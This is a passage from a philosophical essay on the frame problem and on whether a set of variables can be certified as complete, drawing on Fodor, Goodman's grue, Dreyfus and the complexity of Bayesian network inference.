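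A holist can also point out that a change in the background theory can change which readings matter. As Żytkow explains in *What Revisions Does Bootstrap Testing Need?*, Glymour's definition treats confirmation as a relation between evidence, a hypothesis and a theory. The readings above support the gas law for someone who accepts that the pressure gauge is accurate at 220 kilopascals, but they support nothing for someone who believes that it sticks at that point. David Christensen also found examples that satisfied the definition even though the evidence seemed irrelevant to the hypothesis. Glymour revised the definition in response, and Christensen then argued that no similar repair would work.

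Glymour seems to have the stronger argument about how much a single experiment tests. But like Gillies's objection to Quine, it does not limit what could turn out to matter. The investigator with the gas can calculate a pressure and compare it with the gauge, but no calculation from P, V and T produces a quantity they could use to test the claim that nothing else affects the pressure.

### A bare cupboard

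That claim has an unusual logical form. Let S be a set of variables, s their measured values, H the conclusion and K the background. In the strict sense, S is complete for H when, for every further fact F,

P(H | s, F, K) = P(H | s, K).

F has to range over combinations of facts as well as single facts, because of cases like the two light switches. S is complete when no F changes the probability, so the claim that S is complete is a universal negative. One F that changes the probability would refute it, but proving it would require accounting for every fact outside S.

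Many universal negatives are easy to check. Someone can establish that there are no brick houses on Elm Street by walking down it. Simon mentions Mother Hubbard, who could report that her cupboard was bare without going through a list of possible contents. She could see the whole cupboard, and anything in it would have been visible. It is harder to check that no other fact bears on a conclusion, because the facts that might are not all in one place, and a relevant fact may look just like an irrelevant one until somebody discovers the connection.

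Like completeness claims, scientific laws cover cases that nobody has examined, but they specify what kind of thing to examine. To test whether all swans are white, people can look at swans from many places, and those who did so eventually found black ones in Australia. The claim that nothing else matters doesn't specify what else to examine. An investigator may test a hundred further variables and find that none has any effect, but these are the hundred that somebody thought of, and they could differ systematically from the ones that nobody did.

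People can create exceptions by stipulation. Whether a chess move is legal depends on where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the king and rooks have moved, and whether the last move advanced a pawn two squares. The rules make this list complete, so anyone who knows them can certify it without watching a game. But the rules don't list everything that could affect who wins a particular game, such as a player being ill.

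### Four conclusions

People who accept Fodor's premises, or something like them, have drawn conclusions of very different strength:

- everything is relevant to everything;
- nobody can certify a set of variables as complete a priori;
- nobody can certify one by evidence either;
- evidence can support a claim of completeness, but only to a degree.

The premises do not show that everything is relevant. Even if every event has some causal link to every other, the variables already in the set may make the remaining ones uninformative. Pushing the first domino in a row causes the tenth to fall, but someone who has just seen the ninth topple into the tenth learns nothing more about whether the tenth will fall by finding out what started the row. Everything would be relevant only if no set of known facts ever made the rest uninformative, and the dominoes are a counterexample.

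The premises do support the conclusion that nobody can certify a set of variables as complete a priori, for any claim about the world that people have not made true by stipulation. This holds even without the picture of a connected universe. If judgments of irrelevance rest on theories that may turn out false, and the evidence for those theories comes from experience, then nobody can establish completeness before having any experience. This applies equally to astronomers, doctors and engineers who want to prove an AI system safe relative to a fixed world model.

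If "certify" means proving beyond any possibility of error, evidence can't certify completeness, but it can't certify the gas law either. If it means giving good reason for confidence, the premises don't rule it out, because a theory that people may have to revise can still be very well supported. A sceptic would need a further premise, such as the underdetermination thesis, which holds that no evidence can settle the choice between theories. Some rival theory with an extra variable would then always do as well as the original. Norton (2003) argues that this thesis is little more than speculation and relies on an impoverished account of induction. More careful accounts, in his view, guarantee neither underdetermination nor the holism that usually goes with it. His criticism seems right at least in that a rival may fit the data equally well and still be less credible, as with Fodor's two astrophysical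 theories.

An omitted variable often leaves traces, so there can be evidence that a set of variables is complete. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set them separately in about 500. Suppose the safe also has an eleventh dial at the back, which the thief doesn't know about. If all ten dials click and the door stays shut, the thief learns that something is missing, but not what. But if the hidden dial is already at its correct setting, the door opens and the thief wrongly concludes that the safe has only ten dials.

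Some invented numbers show how far such evidence can go. Before testing a model, an engineer gives 80% to its variables being complete. She gives 10% to an omitted factor that varies during the tests and would spoil one trial in a hundred. The remaining 10% goes to an omitted factor that stays constant throughout the tests, like the hidden dial, and so spoils none. She then runs 1,000 trials, and all of them succeed. If the varying factor existed, the chance of this would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so she can practically dismiss it. The probability that the variables are complete becomes

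0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.00004 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

A million more successes under the same conditions would leave it at 0.89, because they are just as likely if the constant factor exists.

This also limits confidence in any larger claim that includes completeness. In *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, Florian Boge uses the fact that a hypothesis can't be more probable than anything it implies. If the evidence doesn't raise the probability of one part of a hypothesis, the probability of the whole can't exceed that part's initial probability. Boge is arguing against scientific realism, the view that successful theories are probably true. One of his examples is Maxwell's equations, which make claims about what electric currents and fields are as well as how they are related. The same rule applies to a model. Suppose the engineer becomes 99.99% sure that her model correctly describes the effects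 of its own variables. Her confidence that it does so and also leaves out nothing important still can't exceed 89%.

Boge would probably deny that her trials had confirmed completeness. He holds that evidence for a hypothesis confirms one of its parts only if no rival without that part does at least as well, and the constant factor provides such a rival. On his account, a rise in probability isn't enough for confirmation. But someone deciding whether to rely on the model has reason to care that the probability rose from 80% to 89%, even if that rise doesn't count as confirmation.

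The engineer has very little to base the 10% for a constant factor on, because it covers factors she hasn't thought of. She can reduce it by running trials in other seasons and places and with other operators, so that conditions also vary in ways she did not plan. Trials under similar conditions can miss a relevant factor. For example, a thousand measurements of the gas law at ordinary pressures would suggest that the kind of gas is irrelevant, because samples with the same number of molecules have nearly the same k whichever gas they contain. But at room temperature and about sixty times atmospheric pressure, carbon dioxide turns into a liquid while nitrogen stays a gas.

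## Two further arguments, from vocabulary and from context

Two other arguments lead to the conclusion that nobody can certify a set of variables as complete a priori, and neither assumes that everything in the world is connected. The first is about the vocabulary in which people describe things. An investigator testing the gas law has words for the things that might matter, such as the pressure and the kind of gas, but other investigators may not. The second is about how relevance depends on context.

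### Fridgeons and lamps

In 1987 Fodor questioned whether the inertia rule, the default assumption that properties persist, can be justified on the grounds that most things stay the same when something happens. Some events, such as a bomb exploding in a room, change a great deal. His deeper objection was that nobody can say whether most properties stay the same without first deciding what counts as a property.

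Fodor invented the fridgeon to make the point. A particle is a fridgeon exactly when his fridge is on, so switching the fridge on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Suppose a description of a tiny world gives the positions of 1,000 particles and says whether the fridge is on. Switching it on changes one fact out of 1,001. If the description also says whether each particle is a fridgeon, the same action changes 1,001 facts out of 2,001. With a hundred such words instead of one, it would change 99% of the facts.

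The AI researcher Murray Shanahan replied in 1997 that a logician can easily represent all this with a single rule stating that every particle is a fridgeon exactly when the fridge is on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but takes Fodor's point to be about metaphysics. The inertia rule is justified only for the right choice of objects and predicates, and a concise notation doesn't show which choice is right.

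Which words are basic depends on where one starts, so applying the rule only to basic words, and not to words defined from them, still leaves open which words it covers. Imagine a house with a fridge and ten lamps. We can describe each lamp by whether it is on, or by whether it "agrees", meaning that the lamp and the fridge are both on or both off. We can define "agrees" from "on", but we can also define "on" from "agrees", since a lamp is on if it agrees while the fridge is on, or disagrees while the fridge is off. Now suppose everything is off, so that all ten lamps agree, and someone then switches on the fridge. A reasoner who applies inertia to "on" expects the lamps to stay off, while one who applies it to "agrees" expects them to keep agreeing, and so to light up.

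In an ordinary house the lamps stay off, but if one master switch controlled the fridge and the lamps, the reasoner who used "agrees" would be right. We know which word to use because we know how people wire houses.

### Grue

In 1954 Goodman had raised the same difficulty about prediction. He defined "grue" as a word that applies only to green things before a certain time, say the start of 2030, and only to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far was green, and was therefore also grue. From the same evidence, someone who projects "green" into the future expects the emeralds of 2030 to be green, and someone who projects "grue" expects them to be blue.

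The engineer with her 1,000 successful trials is in a similar position. Her results fit the hypothesis that her variables are complete, but they fit just as well with the hypothesis that the variables are complete until the end of this year and leave out something important after that. She will rightly give the second, odder hypothesis very little credence, but the trials are not her reason, because both hypotheses predict the results she got.

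Fridgeons, however, don't make a complete set of variables incomplete. If the set already includes the state of the fridge, learning that some particle is a fridgeon adds nothing. In general, a complete set stays complete under any one-to-one translation into other words, because the translation preserves the information. But the evidence that a set is complete does depend on vocabulary, because to use that evidence people have to carry expectations over from past cases to new ones.

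Sperber and Wilson reply to Fodor that nothing further follows from the fact that a particle is a fridgeon, so the inference isn't worth the effort. Someone who learns that food is refrigerated, however, can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have consequences of their own. They say that people have a theory of refrigeration but none of "fridgeonization". This explains well why nobody thinks about fridgeons, but it doesn't help with the lamps, because someone who reasons with "agrees" can draw just as many conclusions as someone who reasons with "on". Sperber and Wilson also admit that some odd concepts, such as those of astrology, have plenty of consequences. They reply that cognition does its biological work mostly through roughly true theories, which give an organism some control over its surroundings. But a person needs experience to find out which theories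 are roughly true.

Goodman thought people are right to prefer "green" to "grue" because they have often used "green", or words that apply to the same things, in predictions, and nobody has used "grue". He called words with this history entrenched. Past success alone would not favor "green", since predictions about emeralds before 2030 come out the same with either word. Entrenchment describes fairly well how people choose between words, but it leaves open why predictions made with entrenched words should come true.

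*Counterfactuals and Grue* describes another popular strategy, which uses a version of "grue" that means green and observed, or blue and unobserved. If nobody had observed a certain green emerald, it would still have been green but not grue. Anyone who thinks that looking at an emerald doesn't affect its colour will accept this difference. But someone who projects "grue" expects unobserved emeralds to be blue, and would deny that this one would still have been green.

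Sometimes the word for something relevant does not exist yet. In 1896 Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts had darkened photographic plates wrapped in black paper. A careful photographer listing everything that could spoil a plate in 1890 would have thought of light, heat, damp and chemical fumes, but could not have included radioactivity because nobody had the concept. Goodman allowed new words to gain some entrenchment from older, related ones, which helps a scientist decide whether to trust a new word but not to think of it.

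### Choosing variables for causal models

Choosing a vocabulary is an ordinary part of building a causal model. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a standard example about total cholesterol. In a simplified version, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose a patient has 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, 180 in all. A doctor could bring the total down to 170 by reducing LDL to 120, which would make heart disease less likely, or by reducing HDL to 40, which would make it more likely. So lowering the total by 10 has no single effect on the risk of heart disease. Better data would not help, because the problem is the choice of variable.

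In 2016 the philosopher James Woodward proposed seven criteria for choosing better variables. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) sets them out. Among other things, modellers should look for variables that somebody could in principle manipulate independently of the other variables and with unambiguous effects. They should also look for causal relationships that stay stable when background conditions change. These criteria count against total cholesterol. They also count against fridgeons, because nobody can make a particle a fridgeon while leaving the fridge off.

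However, they don't always single out one vocabulary. With separate hot and cold taps, the natural variables are the flow of hot water, h, and the flow of cold, c. With an idealised mixer tap, which has one lever that a user lifts for more water and turns for warmer water, the natural variables are the total flow, s = h + c, and the difference, d = h − c. Each pair of variables determines the other, since h = (s + d)/2 and c = (s − d)/2. Opening the separate hot tap changes h but not c, so it changes both s and d. Turning the mixer's lever changes d but not s, so it changes both h and c. Which variables people can set independently depends on the tap, and someone who saw only the water could not tell which tap it came from.

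In 2007 Peter Spirtes showed that two sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that neither is the correct set. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended the result to linear structural equation models, a common type in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. He also explored how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems could help in choosing between the sets. Even what causes what can depend on the choice. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), Woodward first defined causation relative to a set of variables in 2003, then dropped that restriction from his most general notion of cause in 2008.

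Occasionally a scientific theory gives a reason for preferring one vocabulary. Rice discusses an argument by the philosopher Robert Batterman about bodies made of very many particles. A theorem of physics implies that such a body recovers from a small push in the same way as from a chance fluctuation inside it. Batterman infers that structures larger than atoms but smaller than the whole body are real and important, and that variables describing them are the right ones to use. This is a very strong reason for preferring a vocabulary, but it comes from physics, and many sciences have nothing like it.

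Rice thinks modellers mostly have to choose from what is available. One of his cases is Martha Garlick and colleagues' model of how chronic wasting disease spreads among mule deer. They divided the landscape into blocks 30 kilometres square because the existing measurements were on that scale. They ignored differences between seasons and sexes so they could use a technique for averaging over fine detail. With the averaging, simulating one year took 3.85 seconds instead of 45 hours. Rice concludes that scientists can usually say only that their variables are the best of those they could build a workable model with. This seems a fair account of practice. It also means that a factor may be missing from a model because nobody had measured it or because it didn't suit the technique, and neither is evidence that the factor doesn't matter.

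### A regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that what is relevant depends on context. If a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that somebody can now fill the cup. If it takes the cup out to clean the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. A programmer could write a list of relevant facts for each job, but the robot would then need a way to select the right one.

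That is easy if the owner gives an order. It is harder if the robot has to work out what is going on. A cloth in the owner's hand suggests cleaning, unless the owner is drying the dishes or has just spilled some milk. To interpret the cloth, the robot has to recognise a wider situation, and it needs clues for that as well. The argument runs:

1. What is relevant depends on the context.
2. A program can recognise a context only by picking out relevant features of its surroundings.
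3. Which features are relevant for this purpose depends on a broader context.
4. So the program must first recognise the broader context, and before that a still broader one, without end.

Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". The regress would stop if some features indicated the context whatever else was happening, and classical AI researchers could reasonably hope to find some. A smoke alarm comes close, although in a kitchen it may mean only burnt toast. A program could also guess the context from a few clues, act on the guess and correct it later, as people seem to do all the time. Guessing ends the regress in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is using the right list.

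For this reason the argument bears on completeness even if it fails as an objection to AI. Even if a designer had perfect lists for making tea and for cleaning, the robot could still mistake one job for the other or encounter a situation for which nobody had written a list.

### Skill in place of lists

Dreyfus, following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, responded to the regress by denying that people normally recognise contexts by selecting features. He argued that people are always in some context already, so they do not have to work out from outside which one they are in. A cook is already cooking when the milk begins to boil over, and reaches for the pan without surveying the kitchen. On this view, the regress arises only for a system that stores the world as a list of facts, not in skilled bodily activity. Language models have no bodies, so they are an obvious test of how much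 of this skill needs one.

Michael Wheeler, a philosopher who also draws on Heidegger, divides the problem into two. The intra-context problem is how a mechanism can act appropriately and flexibly within a context. The inter-context problem is how it can do so when there is no limit to the new contexts it may meet.

Crickets show how a body can solve the problem within a context. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards the male's song. Her ears and nerves respond so selectively to its pitch and rhythm that most other sounds do not affect her course, and she does not need to sort sounds into relevant and irrelevant ones. In the 1990s Barbara Webb built robots that found the source of a cricket's song in a similar way. This definite mechanism works, but like other encapsulated processes it does so by ignoring nearly everything else, so a female cricket will also walk towards a loudspeaker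 playing the song.

Dreyfus made a related complaint about Rodney Brooks's early robots, which reacted to their surroundings without consulting a central store of facts. He thought they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant. He preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In Freeman's account, brain activity settles into one of several stable patterns, called attractors, as a ball on hilly ground rolls into a valley. Past experience shapes the attractors, and a new stimulus moves the activity into one of them without any search through stored facts.

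This could explain how an animal responds quickly to a familiar kind of situation. It is less clear what happens when no existing valley suits the situation, or when something from a distant subject turns out to matter, as plumbing did for electricity. Dreyfus thought that people's "background familiarity" with how things behave lets them step back and figure out what is relevant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he did not explain how they figure this out.

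Wheeler answers the inter-context problem by proposing a system in which each part influences and is influenced by many others. Such a system might reorganise itself as a whole when the context changes, without any one part determining what is relevant. But the description also fits the weather, which constantly reorganises itself without adapting to anything. So Wheeler has identified a kind of system that could switch contexts, without yet explaining what would make it switch to the right one.

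Even if all of this succeeded, it would not help anyone certify a list. If a cook's understanding of a kitchen is not a list of facts, an engineer who interviews the cook and writes down the answers may miss things the cook deals with every day without noticing.

### Whether finding relevance is a computation

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues go further than Dreyfus. They argue that finding what is relevant is not a computation, and that every living thing does it, including bacteria. What matters in an environment depends on the creature. A single-celled paramecium has to drill through water as if through syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices its viscosity.

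Jaeger and colleagues distinguish small worlds, in which every problem is well defined from the start, from the large world in which organisms live. They hold that an algorithm works only in a small world that somebody has set up for it. In the large world, nobody can list in advance the features that might matter, and those features share no property by which a program could detect them. A program that searches for them needs a space to search, and choosing that space is a further search, which needs its own space, and so on. Organisms do find what is relevant, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms don't do this by following an algorithm.

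They describe a cycle instead of an algorithm. An organism has goals, the first of which is to stay alive, and a repertoire of actions. Its surroundings provide affordances, which are opportunities and obstacles such as an open or closed door. Each action changes the affordances, and the new affordances affect which goals are worth pursuing and what the organism does next. A bacterium that meets food and poison in the same place, for instance, has reason both to approach and to retreat.

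The example of the bacterium raises a problem for this argument, though. Jaeger and colleagues describe its swimming as a habit with very little flexibility, which evolved by trial and error over many generations. If such a habit is enough for finding what is relevant, the regress never starts, because evolution has given the bacterium a starting point. A programmer could give a program one too. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the bacterium pursues its own goals, whereas the program's goals are set by someone else. That difference may be important, but the regress was supposed to show a limit on what algorithms can do, regardless of who sets their goals.

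They also concede that algorithms can mimic the process, and claim only that no algorithm can capture all of it. They compare this with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. But those theorems are about formal systems, so they don't imply anything about paramecia without a further argument.

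Jaeger and colleagues rely on the biologist Robert Rosen for that argument. He defined an organism as a material system closed to efficient causation. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains this to mean that the reason any component is there lies within the system. A cell's enzymes come from processes in the cell that depend on other enzymes, whereas a car's engine comes from a factory. Rosen argued that no computation can completely describe such a system.

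Rosen's best-known example needs only three reactions. A substance f helps to turn A into B, another substance Φ helps to turn B into f, and B helps to turn f into Φ. Gatherer and Galpin (2013) simulated these reactions in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*. In some runs the reactions settled into a steady state, with about 577 molecules of Φ, 495 of B and 286 of f, and in others they stopped altogether. Some settings could lead to either outcome. Gatherer and Galpin did not claim to have refuted Rosen, because they had no formal proof that the system is computable. Rosen's followers also distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's behaviour, from a model, which must have the same internal pattern of causes. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) similarly defend Rosen's view in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. They accept that computers can simulate living things in specific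 respects, but deny that an algorithm can fully describe how living things produce the conditions of their own existence.

On that reading, the claim could be true even if a program picked out the relevant facts as reliably as an animal does. The cycle of goals, actions and affordances is also too general to be a mechanism, since it doesn't predict which features an organism will respond to in a situation that nobody has studied. Finally, the argument assumes that nobody can state in advance which features might matter, so it gives no independent support to the conclusion about completeness.

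## Whether unbounded relevance makes reasoning intractable

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no algorithm can fully capture how living things find what is relevant. Fodor had already come close to saying this about human thought, although he spent much of his career defending the view that thinking is computation. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that this view will probably succeed for perception and parsing speech, but fail for forming beliefs and making plans. This claim about minds goes well beyond the claim that nobody can certify a set of variables as complete a priori.

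### Local symbols and global properties

On the computational theory of mind, thoughts are something like sentences in the head, and thinking transforms them by rules that depend only on their form. Fodor compared form to spelling because both are local: anyone can check how a word is spelled without looking at other words. Collins (2001) gives the example of a vending machine, which releases a can because of a fifty-pence coin's size, shape and density. The coin's value, which depends on the state and other institutions, plays no part in the mechanism. The theory holds that thoughts also have their effects through their local features.

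But some of what matters in reasoning is global, meaning that it depends on a thought's relation to other thoughts. Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. It seriously complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. Clarke, in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, lists simplicity, relevance, strength and centrality as the global properties that worried Fodor. The argument runs:

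1. Mental computation responds only to the local features of thoughts.
2. How much a thought complicates a plan or theory depends on the rest of that plan or theory.
3. People take this into account when they plan and when they decide what to believe.
4. So some human thinking is not computation over local features.

A defender of the computational theory could treat a whole plan or theory as one long symbol that contains everything relevant. Fodor thought this was hopeless because any belief might be relevant, so the symbol would have to include everything the person believes, and the mind would have to process all of it at once.

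In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker objects that Fodor modelled computation on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads one square of a tape at a time. Nobody proposes it as a design for the brain, and other computers can process many items at once. This weakens the first premise, but a computer that processes many items at once still needs a way to avoid processing every item.

### Constant contributions with varying results

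Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, think the argument fails even for ordinary symbol processing. Fodor assumed that if a thought's form determined its effect on simplicity, the thought would have to change every theory's simplicity by the same amount. They reply that the same contribution can have different results. Adding a gram of matter to the Moon hardly changes its size, but adding one to a star on the brink of collapse might make it shrink enormously.

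Fodor had discussed a similar case. Whether adding "John loves Mary" to a text makes the total number of words odd or even depends on the text, but the sentence always contributes three words. He denied that simplicity works like this, because a thought doesn't add the same amount of complexity to every theory.

Ludwig and Schneider argue that unbounded relevance need not make reasoning intractable. They measure the complexity of a shape by the number of its sides. Three equal squares arranged in an L have an outline with six sides, and adding a fourth square to fill the gap reduces this to four. Placing the same small square against a larger one, with their bottom edges in line, instead raises the number of sides from four to six, although the added square has four sides in both cases.

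A program could handle the trip to Chicago in the same way. Suppose it measures a plan's complexity by the number of steps and has a rule that a boat needs either wind or an engine. Given the information that there will be no wind, it adds two steps to the sailing plan, hiring an engine and buying fuel, and none to the driving plan. Each operation compares the forms of only a few sentences, but the result depends on the whole plan.

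This seems to refute the claim that computation can't respond to global properties at all. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, also questions how much people respond to them. He argues that even if simplicity is part of what makes a belief rational, it doesn't follow that people's thinking meets that standard. Fodor could reply that people do sometimes judge one explanation simpler than another, and that even a rough judgment needs a mechanism.

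Fodor's best answer is that checking for relevance this way could take too much computation. The program compared the news about the wind with a plan of perhaps ten sentences, whereas a person has a vast number of beliefs. Ludwig and Schneider accept that this problem remains, but consider it a puzzle for research rather than an objection in principle. *Yes, it does*, another reply to Fodor's book, agrees that relevance is a serious research issue but denies that it justifies his pessimism.

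### Hints from elsewhere in the mind

A process can also be sensitive to distant facts without searching for them. McClamrock bases this point on priming, in which one stimulus makes another easier to recognise. For example, people recognise "doctor" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "nurse". He suggests that something similar happens when people look at a picture that looks like a meaningless pattern until somebody tells them it shows a Dalmatian sniffing the ground. They then see the dog and can say which paw is farthest forward.

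McClamrock proposes that the rest of the mind gives the visual system a candidate, which the visual system tests using its own limited resources. Any belief might lead to a candidate, including one about who owns the dog, so vision can be sensitive to everything a person knows while its own processing stays local. He suggests that other kinds of thinking could work the same way.

Fodor could reply that this only moves the problem elsewhere. Somebody told the viewers about the Dalmatian, but when nobody gives a hint, some other process has to come up with the right one, and that process may need to draw on anything the person knows. McClamrock doesn't claim to have explained how that process works. He holds only that the philosophical arguments don't justify despair, and that success or failure in psychology will settle the question.

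### When to stop thinking

In 1987 Fodor described the difficulty as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". His example in 2000 was a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. They can't search all their beliefs first, because they have far too many. The philosopher Peter Carruthers was more hopeful than Fodor about solving the problem, but he shared this worry. He wrote in *On Fodor's Problem* that a process which had to consult all of a person's beliefs would face "an unmanageable combinatorial explosion".

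Unbounded relevance would make reasoning intractable if a reasoner had to examine every combination of its beliefs. Fifty beliefs have 2⁵⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁵, and a computer that examined a billion subsets a second would need 13 days. With 60 beliefs it would need more than 36 years, and with 100 about 40 trillion years. But if it examined only pairs, the same computer could check a million beliefs, which form about 500 billion pairs, in just over eight minutes.

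So the amount of computation depends on what the process does with the beliefs. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, complain that Fodor and Carruthers never specified this. They point out that searching a very large store can take little computation. If the items are in order and each comparison eliminates half of those that remain, finding one item among a billion takes about 30 comparisons. Search engines can search billions of pages for given words in a fraction of a second.

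Fodor's best answer is that an index helps only if somebody has indexed the right feature. A robot putting up a shelf can quickly find every belief that mentions drilling, but this search will miss its belief about the gas pipe, which doesn't mention drilling. Shanahan and Baars consider a similar case, where a relevant conclusion follows from stored beliefs that show no sign of being relevant. They reply that people often miss such conclusions too, so a theory of human thought doesn't have to explain how anyone could find them all. This is a fair defence of computational psychology, but it doesn't help the robot find the belief it needs to avoid drilling into the pipe.

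### What the complexity results prove

Computer scientists have proved exact results about a related task, inference in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it directly influences, without forming a loop. The variables with arrows into X are its parents. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

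P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, such as the probability of measles given a rash.

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

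As Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains, the proof depends on the fact that a network can encode a logical puzzle. The puzzle is whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of statements makes a given formula true. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not-A or C).

Let separate fair coin tosses determine whether A, B and C are true, and add a variable F that is true exactly when the formula is. For long formulas, the network can check one part at a time, which keeps the tables small. Four of the eight possible assignments make the formula true, so P(F) = 4/8 = 1/2. If no assignment did, P(F) would be zero. A fast method for computing P(F) in every case would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. It would also count the solutions, since with n statements there are 2ⁿ × P(F) of them. Computer scientists believe that counting solutions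 is much harder than finding out whether any exist. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, report that inference is at least as hard as counting.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing an answer within a fixed distance of the true probability is also NP-hard. According to the textbook section *Probabilistic Inference*, this holds for any distance below one half. Always answering "one half" gives an error of at most one half, so no fast deterministic method can guarantee a better result in every network unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Dagum and Luby also proved that guaranteeing an answer within a fixed ratio of the true probability is NP-hard. Randomized methods that succeed with high probability have the same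 limits, unless they can solve every problem in NP quickly.

But many networks are easier. Huggins reports that in 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised method with guaranteed accuracy for networks without extreme probabilities. Their condition uses the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable's table gives for each of its values. If the probability of a rash is always between 0.2 and 0.6, whatever the state of its causes, the ratio is 3 for having a rash and 2 for not having one. For F the ratio is infinite, because its parents make it either certain or impossible. Huggins concludes that deterministic relationships like this make inference hard.

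These theorems concern the worst case for a fixed list of variables, and they don't depend on isotropy. An encapsulated process with a few hundred highly interdependent variables could be intractable, while a process with a million variables might not be. So the theorems are as much evidence against Fodor's assumption that encapsulation makes a process tractable as they are for his pessimism about the rest of the mind.

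### The halting problem

Dietrich and Fields (2020), in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, consider what happens when the list of things to check is open. They accept that in a closed world with finitely many objects and properties, a program can find what an action changes by checking each one. Their theorem is about a finite agent in a larger environment, part of which it cannot observe. To predict reliably what it will observe next, the agent has to know what is happening in the hidden part and how that affects the part it can observe.

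They conclude that this is exactly as hard as the halting problem, the problem of writing a program that can determine, for any program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

The connection to the halting problem looks weak. One half of the proof starts with an agent that can't deduce the state of its surroundings, and infers that the agent can't solve the halting problem. But this agent lacks information, and the halting problem is unsolvable even with a full description of the program and its input. The other half infers from Turing's theorem that the agent can't deduce even its own next state. But Turing's theorem is about whether a computation will ever stop, and anyone with a full description of the computation can predict its next step by carrying it out.

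Dietrich and Fields also appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it computes a given function. This rules out a universal test for whether a program updates beliefs correctly, though it may still be possible to prove that a particular program does.

Their point about the hidden part of the environment still holds despite these objections. An agent can test its beliefs about that part only by checking what they imply about its observations, so more computation wouldn't help the engineer rule out a factor that stayed constant throughout her trials.

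### Networks with few connections

Bayesian networks also suggest one of the best replies to Fodor, because the amount of computation inference takes depends heavily on how the variables are connected. Consider a chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each directly influenced only by the one before. A table of all their combinations would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, but the chain can be specified with only 1,999 numbers, one for the first variable and two for each of the others.

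Suppose that each variable matches the one before it with probability 0.9. If p is the probability that one variable is "yes", the probability that the next one is "yes" is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

A computer can follow the effects of a change along the whole chain with 999 of these small calculations. Learning the value of any variable still changes the probabilities for all the others, but only very slightly for distant ones. The probability for the twenty-first variable differs by only about one percentage point depending on whether the first is "yes" or "no". If people's beliefs are sparsely connected in a similar way, evidence about any subject can affect beliefs about any other without anyone examining every combination of beliefs.

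Fodor's best answer is to ask how the arrows are chosen. Someone who leaves out an arrow judges that one variable doesn't directly influence another, and like any judgment of irrelevance, this may have to be given up if the theory behind it is. Updating a given network may take little computation, but choosing one is harder, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to draw arrows among just ten variables without forming a loop. Simplicity matters here too, because several networks may fit the same data. Programs that learn networks from data usually examine only a small fraction of the possibilities, which makes the search feasible but may cause them to miss the best network.

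### Using a little information at a time

Carruthers thought that a tractable mind has to consist of modules, but he defined modules less strictly than Fodor did. In his view, a module may accept thoughts about any subject as input, as long as it consults only a limited database while processing them. The language system then combines the modules' outputs. If one module produces "the toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another produces "the toy is by the blue wall", the language system can form a single sentence about a long blue wall. Hearing this sentence in inner speech makes it available to the other modules.

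The philosopher Richard Samuels argued that tractability doesn't require even this much encapsulation. A process must use only a little information on each occasion, but that information can differ each time and come from anywhere. Similarly, someone who reads three books in an afternoon can still have access to the whole library. Carruthers later adopted a similarly weak requirement.

Sperber and Wilson argue that people use some of the relevant evidence they have, but never all of it. They imagine someone choosing a dinner for Granny, who likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in osso buco. The cook settles on osso buco without recalling that Granny once said you couldn't find good veal any more.

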